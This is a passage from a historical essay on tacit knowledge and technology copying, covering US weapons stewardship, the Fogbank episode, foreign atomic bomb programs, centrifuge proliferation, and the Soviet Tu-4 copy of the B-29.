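Losing tacit knowledge would not be enough for disarmament by itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wanted control over fissile material and a change in what states saw as their interests. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

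They also thought a country might lose these skills by accident, while keeping its weapons. Something like this had happened during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Older interviewees remembered that people came to trust their calculations more as the pause went on, particularly after some of the senior staff left, even though they had no way to check them. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated an effect of aging, which threw doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal. In 1995 a senior designer made much the same point about confidence to Gusterson, when he likened an inexperienced designer using a computer code to a drunk driver who is sure of his own judgment.

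*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper from Sandia, a third American weapons laboratory, looked at how these fears had turned out. Its author was an anthropologist who had spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. Scientists there joked about being dinosaurs. One senior engineer doubted that younger colleagues who had never worked at the test site could carry out a test if asked, and he or she asked, "how do you save a dying culture?" But almost fifteen years after testing ended, nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal. The laboratories certified seven types of weapon every year, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without a test.

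The paper concludes that weapons work had become more stable and more contested than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined. It explains the stability by looking beyond technical skill to the community of people who hold it, who share an identity and a belief that their work matters. This suggests that tacit knowledge can survive the loss of its main practice if its holders stay together and find other work to learn from.

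But it doesn't refute the uninvention argument, because MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a complete halt, while the laboratories were spending billions of dollars a year. Certification also shows only that the experts agree, and the pause that began in 1958 had shown that such agreement may mean little. The program's National Ignition Facility, the world's most powerful laser, gave outsiders a rare look at how well the codes predicted a new experiment. The Energy Department complained in a 2012 report that the laser's shots were not producing the energy that the codes had predicted.

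Kidder and the physicist Richard Garwin disliked a program that allowed weapons to change as they were refurbished and then relied on experts to vouch for the result. Kidder preferred to replace old weapons with identical copies of designs that had passed their tests, as Russia later did. That would leave much less to judgment, provided that a factory could make the same thing again after ten or twenty years, which the United States soon had to try to do.

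### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s officials decided to end production and dismantle the facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, began a program to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what followed.

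NNSA knew from the beginning that Fogbank was one of the greatest risks to the program. It planned to open a new production facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practice in a small pilot plant that had survived, and NNSA would consider a substitute material. It soon dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

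The new facility opened about a year late. Work in the pilot plant lapsed when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After it resumed, staff discovered that certain techniques made a large difference to the product's quality. In March 2007 the final batches from the new facility turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its trained technicians ready during the delay. The total was only about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 program to cost.

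According to GAO, NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. NNSA denied this in a set of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had never lost the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, but it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. However, the journal of NNSA's own laboratory at Los Alamos published an article that year titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

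The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret* summarizes that article. Most of the people who had worked on the original process for making Fogbank were no longer available, so staff reconstructed it from historical records. The new process made a purer product, which was unsuitable for the warhead because an impurity in the original material turned out to be essential. Staff had to change the process to put the impurity back.

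The records evidently did not identify the impurity as a requirement. If the original workers did not know about it either, it is an example of what Collins called unrecognized knowledge, like the choice of thread in the sapphire experiments. In that case, a spy who copied every document at the plant in the 1980s and questioned every worker would also have missed it. But once someone discovers such a requirement, they can write it down in one line. Fogbank is good evidence that documents can lack something vital without anyone knowing, but it is not evidence of a skill that words cannot express.

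Missing knowledge was not the only cause of the delay. Replying to a newspaper article that blamed the loss of expertise, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible management and no lack of technical skill. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns for disarmament, argued in *Curating the Stockpile* that the Los Alamos article showed Fogbank had only ever needed some priority. The group also complained that others had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads. Like the designers, nearly everyone who explained the episode had a policy to defend.

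NNSA had planned to open the facility in March 2005 and spend two years relearning how to make Fogbank. The facility opened about a year late, and NNSA later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning therefore took about two years, close to what NNSA had allowed. The year's delay, which drew most of the attention, matches the late opening of the facility, as GAO observed. The two years NNSA had to set aside are a better measure of the effect of lost knowledge, though any new plant would have needed some of that time to get running properly.

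Even so, Fogbank is clearer evidence than most stories about stolen plans. When a rival fails to copy a weapon, the spy may have missed some of the papers, or the rival may lack trained chemists, good machines or money. These problems probably don't explain NNSA's trouble. It had unrestricted access to every surviving document and could call on the whole American weapons complex and private industry for help. It also had working W76 warheads throughout the delay, and the Navy kept the old ones at sea. Owning the finished product did not enable NNSA to make another. Someone who steals a model's weights may likewise be unable to train such a model, though, unlike NNSA with Fogbank, he can copy what he has.

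In another respect, NNSA had a harder task than most copiers, because it had to meet modern safety rules and match the old material closely enough for experts to approve the warhead without a nuclear test. A copier who only needed a material that did the same job could have looked for a different one. NNSA itself looked for a substitute once production ran into trouble, and expected to certify it by the end of 2009, less than three years after starting serious work on it. By then NNSA was making Fogbank again and no longer needed the substitute.

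## Histories of bomb programs that had someone else's design

Unlike NNSA, which was trying to copy its own product, several countries have tried to build an atomic bomb with the help of someone else's design. Historians know roughly what most of them received and how long they then took. MacKenzie and Spinardi used these histories to test their predictions that a copier without contact with the makers needs much of the original effort and that the copy often differs somewhat from the original.

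The comparison starts from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program in which the United States, with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs. Its designers at Los Alamos had no earlier bomb to learn from. Dennis notes that the theoretical physicists expected the design to be very simple, and that some told younger colleagues the problem would be solved once there was enough fissile material. The project made two fissile materials, enriched uranium and plutonium. The designers planned to fire one piece into another, as in a gun, but this would not work with plutonium. They had to develop implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and they were not sure it would work until they tested it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

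The table shows the number of years from when each program began in earnest to its first successful test. The starting years are partly convention. American research on a weapon goes back to 1940, and the Soviet Union had a small wartime project, so both figures could be two or three years higher.

| Program | What it had from others | Fissile material | Time to first successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
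| Los Alamos | No earlier design | Made in the United States | 3 years (1942–1945) |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, but nobody who had worked on it | Made its own | 4 years (1945–1949) |
| Britain | A manual written from memory, and some veterans of Los Alamos | Made its own | 5 years (1947–1952) |
| Livermore | Los Alamos's files, but few experienced designers | Drew on American stocks | 2½ years (1952–1955), after three poor tests |
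| France | No design, as far as historians know | Made its own | 5 years (1955–1960) |
| China | Training, plant designs and fragments about implosion | Made its own, with some Soviet help | 9 years (about 1955–1964) |
| Pakistan | A Chinese design, according to American officials | Made its own, plus a reported Chinese gift | Uncertain: began about 1974, first tested in 1998 |
| Iraq | Published literature, software and bought equipment | Never made enough | No bomb by 1991, after about 15 years |
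| Libya | Equipment and bomb drawings from Khan's network | Never made enough | No bomb; gave up in 2003 |

Every foreign program took longer than Los Alamos, although each started with the knowledge that a bomb was possible and several had much more information than that. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument predicts this. But how long a program took also depended on money, industry and politics, and the effects of these are hard to separate from those of missing skill, even in the two best-documented copies, the Soviet and the British.

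### What Fuchs's papers did for the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, came to America with the British mission. He worked on a method of enriching uranium in New York, then on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos from August 1944. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet program, reports that Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the key facts about implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions.

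Soviet leaders made little use of their spies' reports during the war. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, valued them highly and wrote that they let his side "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But he could not tell his colleagues that the reports existed, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists did the research themselves. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the enemy had planted the reports to draw the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on something with no future. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima.

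In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's papers. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the new design center, someone asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his people still had to do "all the same calculations and experiments".

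Most of the Soviet program's trouble seems to have come from engineering. Chemical engineers had to work out how to cast large, even blocks of explosive, then test repeatedly that the charges went off predictably. The physicists knew little about production. In 1948 the program brought in General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to run production as Khariton's deputy, and another senior engineer took over the electrical system that set off the charges. The bomb they tested in August 1949 was very close to the American one, and participants called the differences minor.

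Some of this repeated work had causes other than missing tacit knowledge. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that the Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid the work independently. A physicist who repeats a calculation in case a spy was fooled may have all the skill he needs. Kurchatov's secrecy must have caused more repetition, since most of his physicists did not know that an answer was already available. Some of what the Soviets lacked was surely written down, in American factory procedures that Fuchs, a theorist, never saw. The explosives are better evidence of missing skill, because the engineers knew what they had to make and still struggled to make it. Even there, a few pages from the right American plant might have helped.

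The Soviet Union also had some help from foreign experts. No member of the Manhattan Project joined its program, but German scientists worked in it after the war and contributed a good deal to uranium enrichment. Holloway argues that Soviet physicists could make good use of the documents only because their own research between 1939 and 1941 had come so far. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the existing skills and equipment that determine how much outside knowledge a recipient can use.

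Together with the *Smyth Report*, the official account that the American government published in August 1945, the papers did give Khariton and his colleagues the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The United States had developed both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, and had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different method. Afterward it relied almost entirely on one of those methods, gaseous diffusion. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, notes in a somewhat bitter tone that Fuchs had worked on this method.

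### How much time spying saved

Americans began estimating the damage as soon as Fuchs was in prison. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. Dean thought that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs was among those who "knew all about it".

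Five months later the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet atomic program as a whole by 18 months or more. The estimate covered four men: Fuchs, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, the American machinist David Greenglass, and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee admitted that Pontecorvo might have betrayed nothing before he fled. To support its estimate, it considered what would have happened if the United States had learned early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. The committee thought the American program would have been 18 months ahead of where it stood in 1951. This method is reasonable, but it measures the information's value to a country with American factories and staff.

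Holloway, who drew on Soviet archives and interviews, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that intelligence saved roughly two or three years. These estimates are closer than they look. If a program that took four years would otherwise have taken between five and seven, the documents saved between a fifth and two-fifths of the time. The documents may have saved the Soviet Union two years even though its program took longer than the Manhattan Project's three.

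Other historians disagree about whether the papers were a shortcut. John Earl Haynes, in an interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, said that spying let the Soviets avoid all the American blind alleys and finish with a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. If he was comparing the Soviet project with the Manhattan Project, he can't be right about time, since the Soviets took four years and the Americans three. His claim about manpower also looks doubtful, because in 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, many of them prisoners doing manual labor. Wellerstein thinks it is very difficult to quantify the time saved, because the Soviets did everything again.

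Khariton's remarks support both sides. He said that his staff had to repeat all the experiments, but he also wrote, after the Cold War, that "the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Klaus Fuchs". Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, quotes this as evidence that Fuchs's contribution was decisive. Pride gave Khariton a reason to stress his own staff's work, so his thanks to a foreign spy carry some weight. The two remarks are compatible, because someone who knows which design works must still do the experiments but can expect them to succeed.

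Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, was replying to a newspaper claim that Oscar Seborer, a newly identified spy, had mattered more than Fuchs. Seborer was an army technician who worked on the bomb's detonating circuit. Carr ranks him with Greenglass, who helped make molds for the explosives, and far below Fuchs, who attended meetings across the laboratory and understood how the parts worked together. The Joint Committee had likewise thought that Greenglass's mechanical details could only add to what a theorist had given. Before the 1949 test, both technicians could pass on only sketches and descriptions, because neither was in the Soviet Union to show anyone how to do the work. Seborer moved there only after the Soviet Union had its bomb. The technicians may therefore have ranked below Fuchs even if practical detail was what the Soviets lacked.

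### Why Britain took longer with more help

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. William Penney, who led the British bomb project, had also watched the Nagasaki explosion and advised the Americans on their 1946 tests. *First Waltz*, a paper on the first British bomb read at London's Science Museum in 2014, credits him with both the formal knowledge and the tacit know-how to pass on the essentials. Britain still needed five years to build its bomb, one more than the Soviet Union, which suggests that personal contact was not what mattered most.

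Congress ended the wartime partnership in August 1946 with a law that forbade sharing atomic information, and in January 1947 a small committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb. The British veterans of Los Alamos had left their written records there, as agreed, so they wrote a manual from memory. They hoped to duplicate the American bomb without repeating what one account called "all the laborious Los Alamos work". The most helpful contributor was Fuchs, who was also a leading source for the Soviet copy. He remembered everything unusually well because he had been reporting it to the Soviet Union, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers with him.

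The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make it. They had worked in many divisions at Los Alamos, but their combined experience did not cover all of its work. For example, their knowledge of plutonium metalworking was sketchy, and none of them knew how to make a vessel that molten plutonium would not corrode. They had also left behind the numerical results of many experiments, which their colleagues in Britain had to repeat. Even where they felt sure of what they knew, as with the shaped explosive charges, they ran into practical problems that they solved only in the last months.

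A 1944 plan assumed that fewer than 400 people could run a British atomic research establishment, including its work on reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the program employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The program had also grown more ambitious, but the increase in staff is still a good measure of how badly the planners had underestimated what they did not know.

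Some of the missing knowledge was explicit. Scientists could use a table of measurements without an apprenticeship, and a single copied notebook could have saved months of experiments. Other delays had nothing to do with knowledge. Britain was short of money after the war, had fewer resources than the United States for producing plutonium, and struggled to get skilled staff from other government departments, which resisted giving them up. Stalin's program did not have these problems. The simplest explanation for Britain's slower progress is that the Soviet Union gave its bomb a higher priority, and that this mattered more than the veterans did.

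France also took five years, with no known foreign design. Its program began in earnest in 1955, and its scientists' wartime work on the Manhattan Project had been on fissile material, not weapons. France did start later, when much more had been published and nuclear engineering was more familiar. Even so, the comparison gives little sign that Britain's manual and veterans saved the country much time.

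The British copy also differed from the original, as the second prediction suggests. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. They then began to worry about an accident during assembly, and in September 1950 Penney reluctantly changed the design of the bomb's core. He changed it again the next year. *First Waltz* attributes the separate British design to incomplete knowledge, the demands of domestic production, and engineers' liking for modifying things. Only incomplete knowledge fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's explanation. The others are choices, and they made the British weapon safer to load and easier to aim than the American weapons of 1946.

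Britain tested a bomb successfully in October 1952 but had not yet mastered production. The air force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, and *First Waltz* describes these as prototypes made by hand. One contemporary assessment called the design sound in principle but "unpolished in the engineering sense", and the improvements it needed were long and expensive. Scientists had drawn up much of the design, with few production engineers among them. The air force first dropped a live atomic bomb in 1956.

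Even the United States, which owned all the documents, could not produce bombs from them for a time in these years. The wartime staff had gone home by the time David Lilienthal took over the US Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947. He found one usable bomb, few people who could assemble the parts of any others, and no capacity to make more.

### Complete files, fragments and purchases

Livermore is the closest example of a program with unlimited documents. When the United States opened this second weapons laboratory in September 1952, staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down. They also had American fissile material, but most of them lacked experience. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, had spent the war mainly on the idea of a hydrogen bomb, and the core of the staff came from a group of about forty at Berkeley, half of them physicists who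 had recently finished their doctorates. Relations with Los Alamos were poor, which made it harder to ask for help.

Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both fizzled. The first failed so badly that it left the steel tower standing. Photographers from Los Alamos recorded the tower before Livermore's staff tried to pull it down with a jeep. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The lab had its first success in March 1955.

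Dennis correctly concludes that even well-trained people with equal access to classified information found it difficult to make a weapon. But rather than copy an existing weapon, Livermore had deliberately set out to do something different from Los Alamos, using a new nuclear material that might allow smaller bombs. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a newcomer could have reproduced the Nagasaki bomb from the files. They are better evidence that the files on an older design were not enough to improve on it. The new laboratory could also tolerate failure because it had plenty of fissile material and a test site.

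The Soviet Union gave China a lot of general training but much less knowledge of weapons. In 1957 it promised China a prototype bomb, which would have been far more useful than a drawing, but it broke the promise. Soviet experts did help train thousands of nuclear engineers, supplied a reactor, and handed over design data for a uranium enrichment plant. Their weapons designers shared less, and the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, two of these designers left behind shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese were able to piece together and use. China tested its first bomb in 1964, after an effort that involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained to look for uranium. Its engineers reported difficulties similar to those of the earlier programs, such as molding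 the explosives and casting uranium without bubbles.

Pakistan may have received the most complete help of any of these programs. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, and Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also gave it enough enriched uranium for two bombs. According to an American assessment, Pakistan's engineers still needed several years to master implosion, and one official remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can bake the cake on the first try. Dennis judges that this help sped up the program very little. These accounts deserve caution because they come from officials and from press reports that rest partly on A. Q. Khan's own claims, and Pakistan has published no history that would show when its engineers began working from the Chinese papers. Its first test, in 1998, doesn't show when it first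 had a working bomb, since it had political reasons to wait.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to develop a bomb without a donor. It collected the published literature, obtained computer programs useful for weapons work, and bought specialized furnaces, presses and measuring instruments from companies in at least six Western countries and Japan. According to Carrigan, its centrifuge engineers also had help from a detailed 1960 report by Gernot Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer. Outsiders know the program unusually well because international inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors found at least five bomb designs, none of them ready to build. An American designer called them primitive, though each was better than the one before, and one inspector thought the design so unsafe that he would not want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.

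The inspectors' findings suggest that buying black-boxed equipment did not remove the need for skilled people. A shortage of them held back both bomb design and uranium enrichment. Iraq was also set back in 1981, when Israel bombed the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium. The attack pushed the program toward uranium, generally the harder route. Iraq then built copies of a type of enrichment machine that the Manhattan Project had used. Dennis thinks that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's progress because they expected it to start where other countries had left off, when it was repeating their early work.

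Khan, who ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised to sell Libya a complete system for producing weapons, including the means to machine the fissile core. The network also supplied drawings of a warhead, which Libya handed over after it renounced the program in December 2003. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a production system. However, the case is weak evidence about how much a design helps, because Libya never had enough fissile material to try to build a weapon.

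### What the dates leave out

The need to produce fissile material is the biggest obstacle to inferring missing skill from these dates. Every program except Livermore's had to produce its own, which was far more work than designing the bomb. Construction of the American plutonium reactors at Hanford alone employed 45,000 people at its peak. Wellerstein calls fissile material the bulk of the work of making a nuclear weapon and adds that Soviet engineers had to figure out most of it themselves, though they had some stolen information. Carr calls it arguably the hardest part. A reactor takes years to build however much its builders know. The Soviet program may therefore have taken four years mostly because it had to build an industry, and the designers could have been ready early and waiting for plutonium.

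MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Making fissile material also involves craft, so some of the construction time may reflect missing skill, but the histories can't show how much. Livermore's later Nth Country Experiment tested only the design work, by asking inexperienced physicists to design a bomb from published sources.

The first test worked in every well-documented program outside the United States, which is another problem for the thesis, because people who lack an essential skill usually fail a few times before they acquire it, as the laser builders did. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, seems to have partly failed, but little about that program is public.) In contrast to these programs, Livermore failed three times despite having the best access to documents.

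Foreign programs' first tests probably succeeded because the programs had already made their mistakes in earlier trials. They had spent years and a large part of the national research budget on a few kilograms of fissile material, so they tested everything else exhaustively with ordinary explosives. They also chose conservative designs, partly to be sure of success. Los Alamos had likewise fired thousands of trial charges, which cost very little compared with the plutonium. A successful first test therefore shows that a determined state can re-create the necessary skills given time, but not that there were few skills to re-create.

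Hydrogen bombs are harder to fit to the thesis. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. By the usual dates, the Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three. Only France was slower, at eight. Some historians count a Soviet test of 1955 as the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, which would make the Soviet figure six years, still less than the American one. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway regards the Soviet hydrogen bomb as independent work. If re-creating a skill were no easier than creating it, most followers should not have been faster than the pioneer.

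Tacit knowledge may matter less for the step to a hydrogen bomb, as the American designers' testimony suggested. By then each country also had a trained weapons laboratory and a supply of fissile material, so some of what had slowed the first bombs no longer applied. The Americans had those advantages too, but for several years they had no assurance that a hydrogen bomb would work.

### Knowing that it can be done

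Before 1945, French, German and Soviet physicists were less confident than their British and American colleagues that anyone could build an atomic bomb soon enough to matter. Hiroshima showed everyone that it could be done. The Soviet Union learned this without effort, and the knowledge did more to start a full-scale program there than four years of spies' reports had. Later tests had similar effects. The British test of 1952 weakened a belief in France that only a superpower could manage such a project, and the Chinese test of 1964 showed that a country did not need to be highly industrialized to build a bomb.

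In the late 1940s many American scientists argued that the only real secret of the bomb was that it could be built, and that the United States had given this away by using one. Physicists anywhere could study nature, so secrecy could not keep the bomb from them. Wellerstein contrasts this with the view of better-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. They would have pointed to the many industrial techniques that another country would have to laboriously reinvent. For them, secrecy was a way to make a rival's work harder and gain time, and it could succeed even if the rival eventually got the bomb. The two sides were mostly arguing about different goals, and both can claim the Soviet test of 1949 as support, because it ended the American monopoly but took four years of extraordinary effort.

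Knowing that a bomb is possible keeps people going through failures, much as a few days in Moscow sustained the Glasgow physicists, and it persuades governments to pay. Knowing which kind works also lets a program stop paying for alternatives. Suppose a pioneer must try three methods that cost the same and take equally long, and only one turns out to be worth keeping. A follower who knows which one saves two-thirds of the money, but saves no time if the pioneer tried all three side by side, as the United States did with uranium enrichment. This may partly explain why Fuchs's papers, which gave the Soviet Union so much information, seem to have saved it only one to three years, and why the money they saved was probably worth more than the time.

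This kind of information also leaks in ways that no security system can prevent. The scientists in every program listed after Los Alamos in the table knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could work, including the French, who seem to have had no stolen design. The histories suggest that what a design added to this knowledge was useful but fairly limited.

### Kemp's objection

All these comparisons treat rebuilding as slow and difficult. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the most important step has not been slow or difficult for decades. He studied the gas centrifuge, the machine that Iran's technicians had spoiled with their bare hands. He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s version good enough to make weapons material, without foreign help or materials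 that other countries could block.

Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges using "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could probably now match. He also drew on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He argues that centrifuges have become easier to build because the machine has stayed the same, while modern industry has long since surpassed the tools needed to make it, which were the best available in the 1950s.

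This is a serious challenge because it concerns fissile material, which takes most of the effort in a bomb program. It also contradicts the assumption that recreating a skill is not necessarily easier than creating it the first time. If a small team with ordinary machine tools can do in a few years what once required the best engineers in Europe, then the old barrier was partly a shortage of general industrial skill, which has since spread without anyone stealing it.

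Programs described as built "without foreign help" may still have learned a good deal from foreigners. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruit outsiders for significant work, but very often send their own scientists abroad early on and bring them home to build the program. South Africa did this under cover of peaceful research. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and Waldo Stumpf, who later ran its atomic energy board, worked on a German reactor program. None of them received a bomb design, but they came back with experience that no export control would have caught. But most of this training concerned reactors, so it can't explain how other countries learned to build centrifuges.

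Another reply is that a state that has enriched uranium must still turn it into a weapon, and every documented program that used implosion had trouble with it. This limits what Kemp's evidence can show, but it doesn't justify the old timetables, because producing the material probably accounted for most of their length. The history of centrifuges also doesn't prove that tacit knowledge was unnecessary, since Iran's engineers had to discover the need for gloves. Perhaps more importantly, it took them only a matter of weeks.

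Jenkins welcomed Kemp's article but doubted that it would settle whether to restrict the supply of technology or to work on states' reasons for wanting a bomb, a question that had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. Kemp himself acknowledged one remaining barrier, telling MIT News that a state must know how to run a research and development program. He thought that a lack of this knowledge had stopped Libya and possibly Iraq.

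The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar conclusion from archives and interviews on the Iraqi and Libyan programs. *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, Asmussen's review of her book, describes both programs as well funded and notes that both received international assistance. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* summarizes her argument that each dictator had weakened the state to control it. Saddam Hussein fragmented Iraq's administration, and Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions almost entirely, so neither could properly supervise a large technical project. The damage was worse in Libya, which did not come close to building a bomb, while Iraq almost succeeded, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*.

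The ability to run a large project resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge, since it belongs to an organization and a seller can't ship it to a buyer. Dennis points out that Gaddafi had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use. Even if Khan had delivered everything he promised, Libya would still have depended on him for the skill to assemble a bomb. He might even have sold Libya slightly defective equipment without the buyers noticing.

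## Industrial copying: case histories and statistical studies

Atomic bombs are an awkward test of copying because making the fissile material takes most of the work. Aircraft and factories do not have this problem, and governments have copied many more of them. Sometimes the copier had a finished example to work from, but as far as historians know, no bomb program has had another country's bomb to copy.

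### A bomber copied from the original

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. It had no comparable bomber. Andrei Tupolev was designing one, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* describes the project as behind schedule and short of essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29 instead, and the copy became the Tu-4.

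According to Warfare History Network, Tupolev's staff took one aircraft completely apart, left another intact as a standard, and used the third for test flights and crew training. CBS News reported that they measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. People at 900 factories and research institutes worked on the project 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

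Having a complete aircraft spared the copiers the kind of gap that had held up the laser builders, because every part was already in place, even if nobody realized that its position mattered. Staff could also weigh a part, analyze its metal and compare their own version with it. Crews flying the third aircraft could learn how a B-29 should fly.

Tupolev's draftsmen could learn a finished part's exact size by measuring it, but not how much the next one could differ and still work, or how the factory had heated and shaped the metal. Boeing's drawings would have included this information. Without the drawings, the draftsmen had to draw up their own specifications, and Soviet factories had to find their own ways to meet them.

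The measurements caused trouble because Soviet industry used the metric system. The standard skin of the B-29 was aluminum sheet 1/16 of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimeters, which Soviet plants did not make. A 1.5-millimeter sheet would have been about 5.5 percent thinner, and so weaker, while a 2-millimeter sheet would have been 26 percent heavier. Accounts differ on what Tupolev did. *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014) says he decided early on to keep the American units because converting them would take too long, whereas Warfare History Network says his staff converted the thicknesses to metric. Both could be true if the drawings kept the inches and the factories had to use the metal they could get. Soviet industry also had to reproduce alloys that were new to it.

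MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4* calls the aircraft a "bolt-for-bolt" copy but lists its engines as Soviet, designed by Arkady Shvetsov. For the engines, then, the project relied on what Soviet designers already knew how to build. Elsewhere, the staff had good reason to copy even details that made no difference, because they worked under threat of punishment and feared that a colleague would report any departure from the original to the police.

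The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about two years from the American order for prototypes in 1940 to the B-29's first flight in 1942. Copying the bomber took hardly less time than developing it, although Tupolev was also preparing for mass production and Boeing had studied the design before the order. A more useful comparison is with a Soviet-designed heavy bomber. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, Soviet commanders did not expect one to enter service until the early 1950s, so the copy probably saved a few years.

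Building the Tu-4 took much of the effort that the original bomber had, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict. But according to the accounts, much of the trouble came from alloys, sheet metal and units of measurement, and a country can lack these without lacking tacit knowledge. The Tu-4 is better evidence that an aircraft industry with experienced designers and almost unlimited labor could copy the most advanced bomber of its day in two years without any help from its makers.

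### Why a modern fighter is harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that catching up by copying has become much harder. They were responding to a common view among scholars of international relations that latecomers have an advantage because they can use others' research and avoid their mistakes. Gilli and Gilli argue that this works only if the copier can acquire the necessary factories and skills fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads. They think both conditions held around 1900. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made ships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

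Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each added component can interfere with those already there. With *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 components make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. In most pairs the components never affect each other, but designers have to find the pairs in which they do. Gilli and Gilli argue that this takes experience that an organization builds up over many projects and cannot easily write down.

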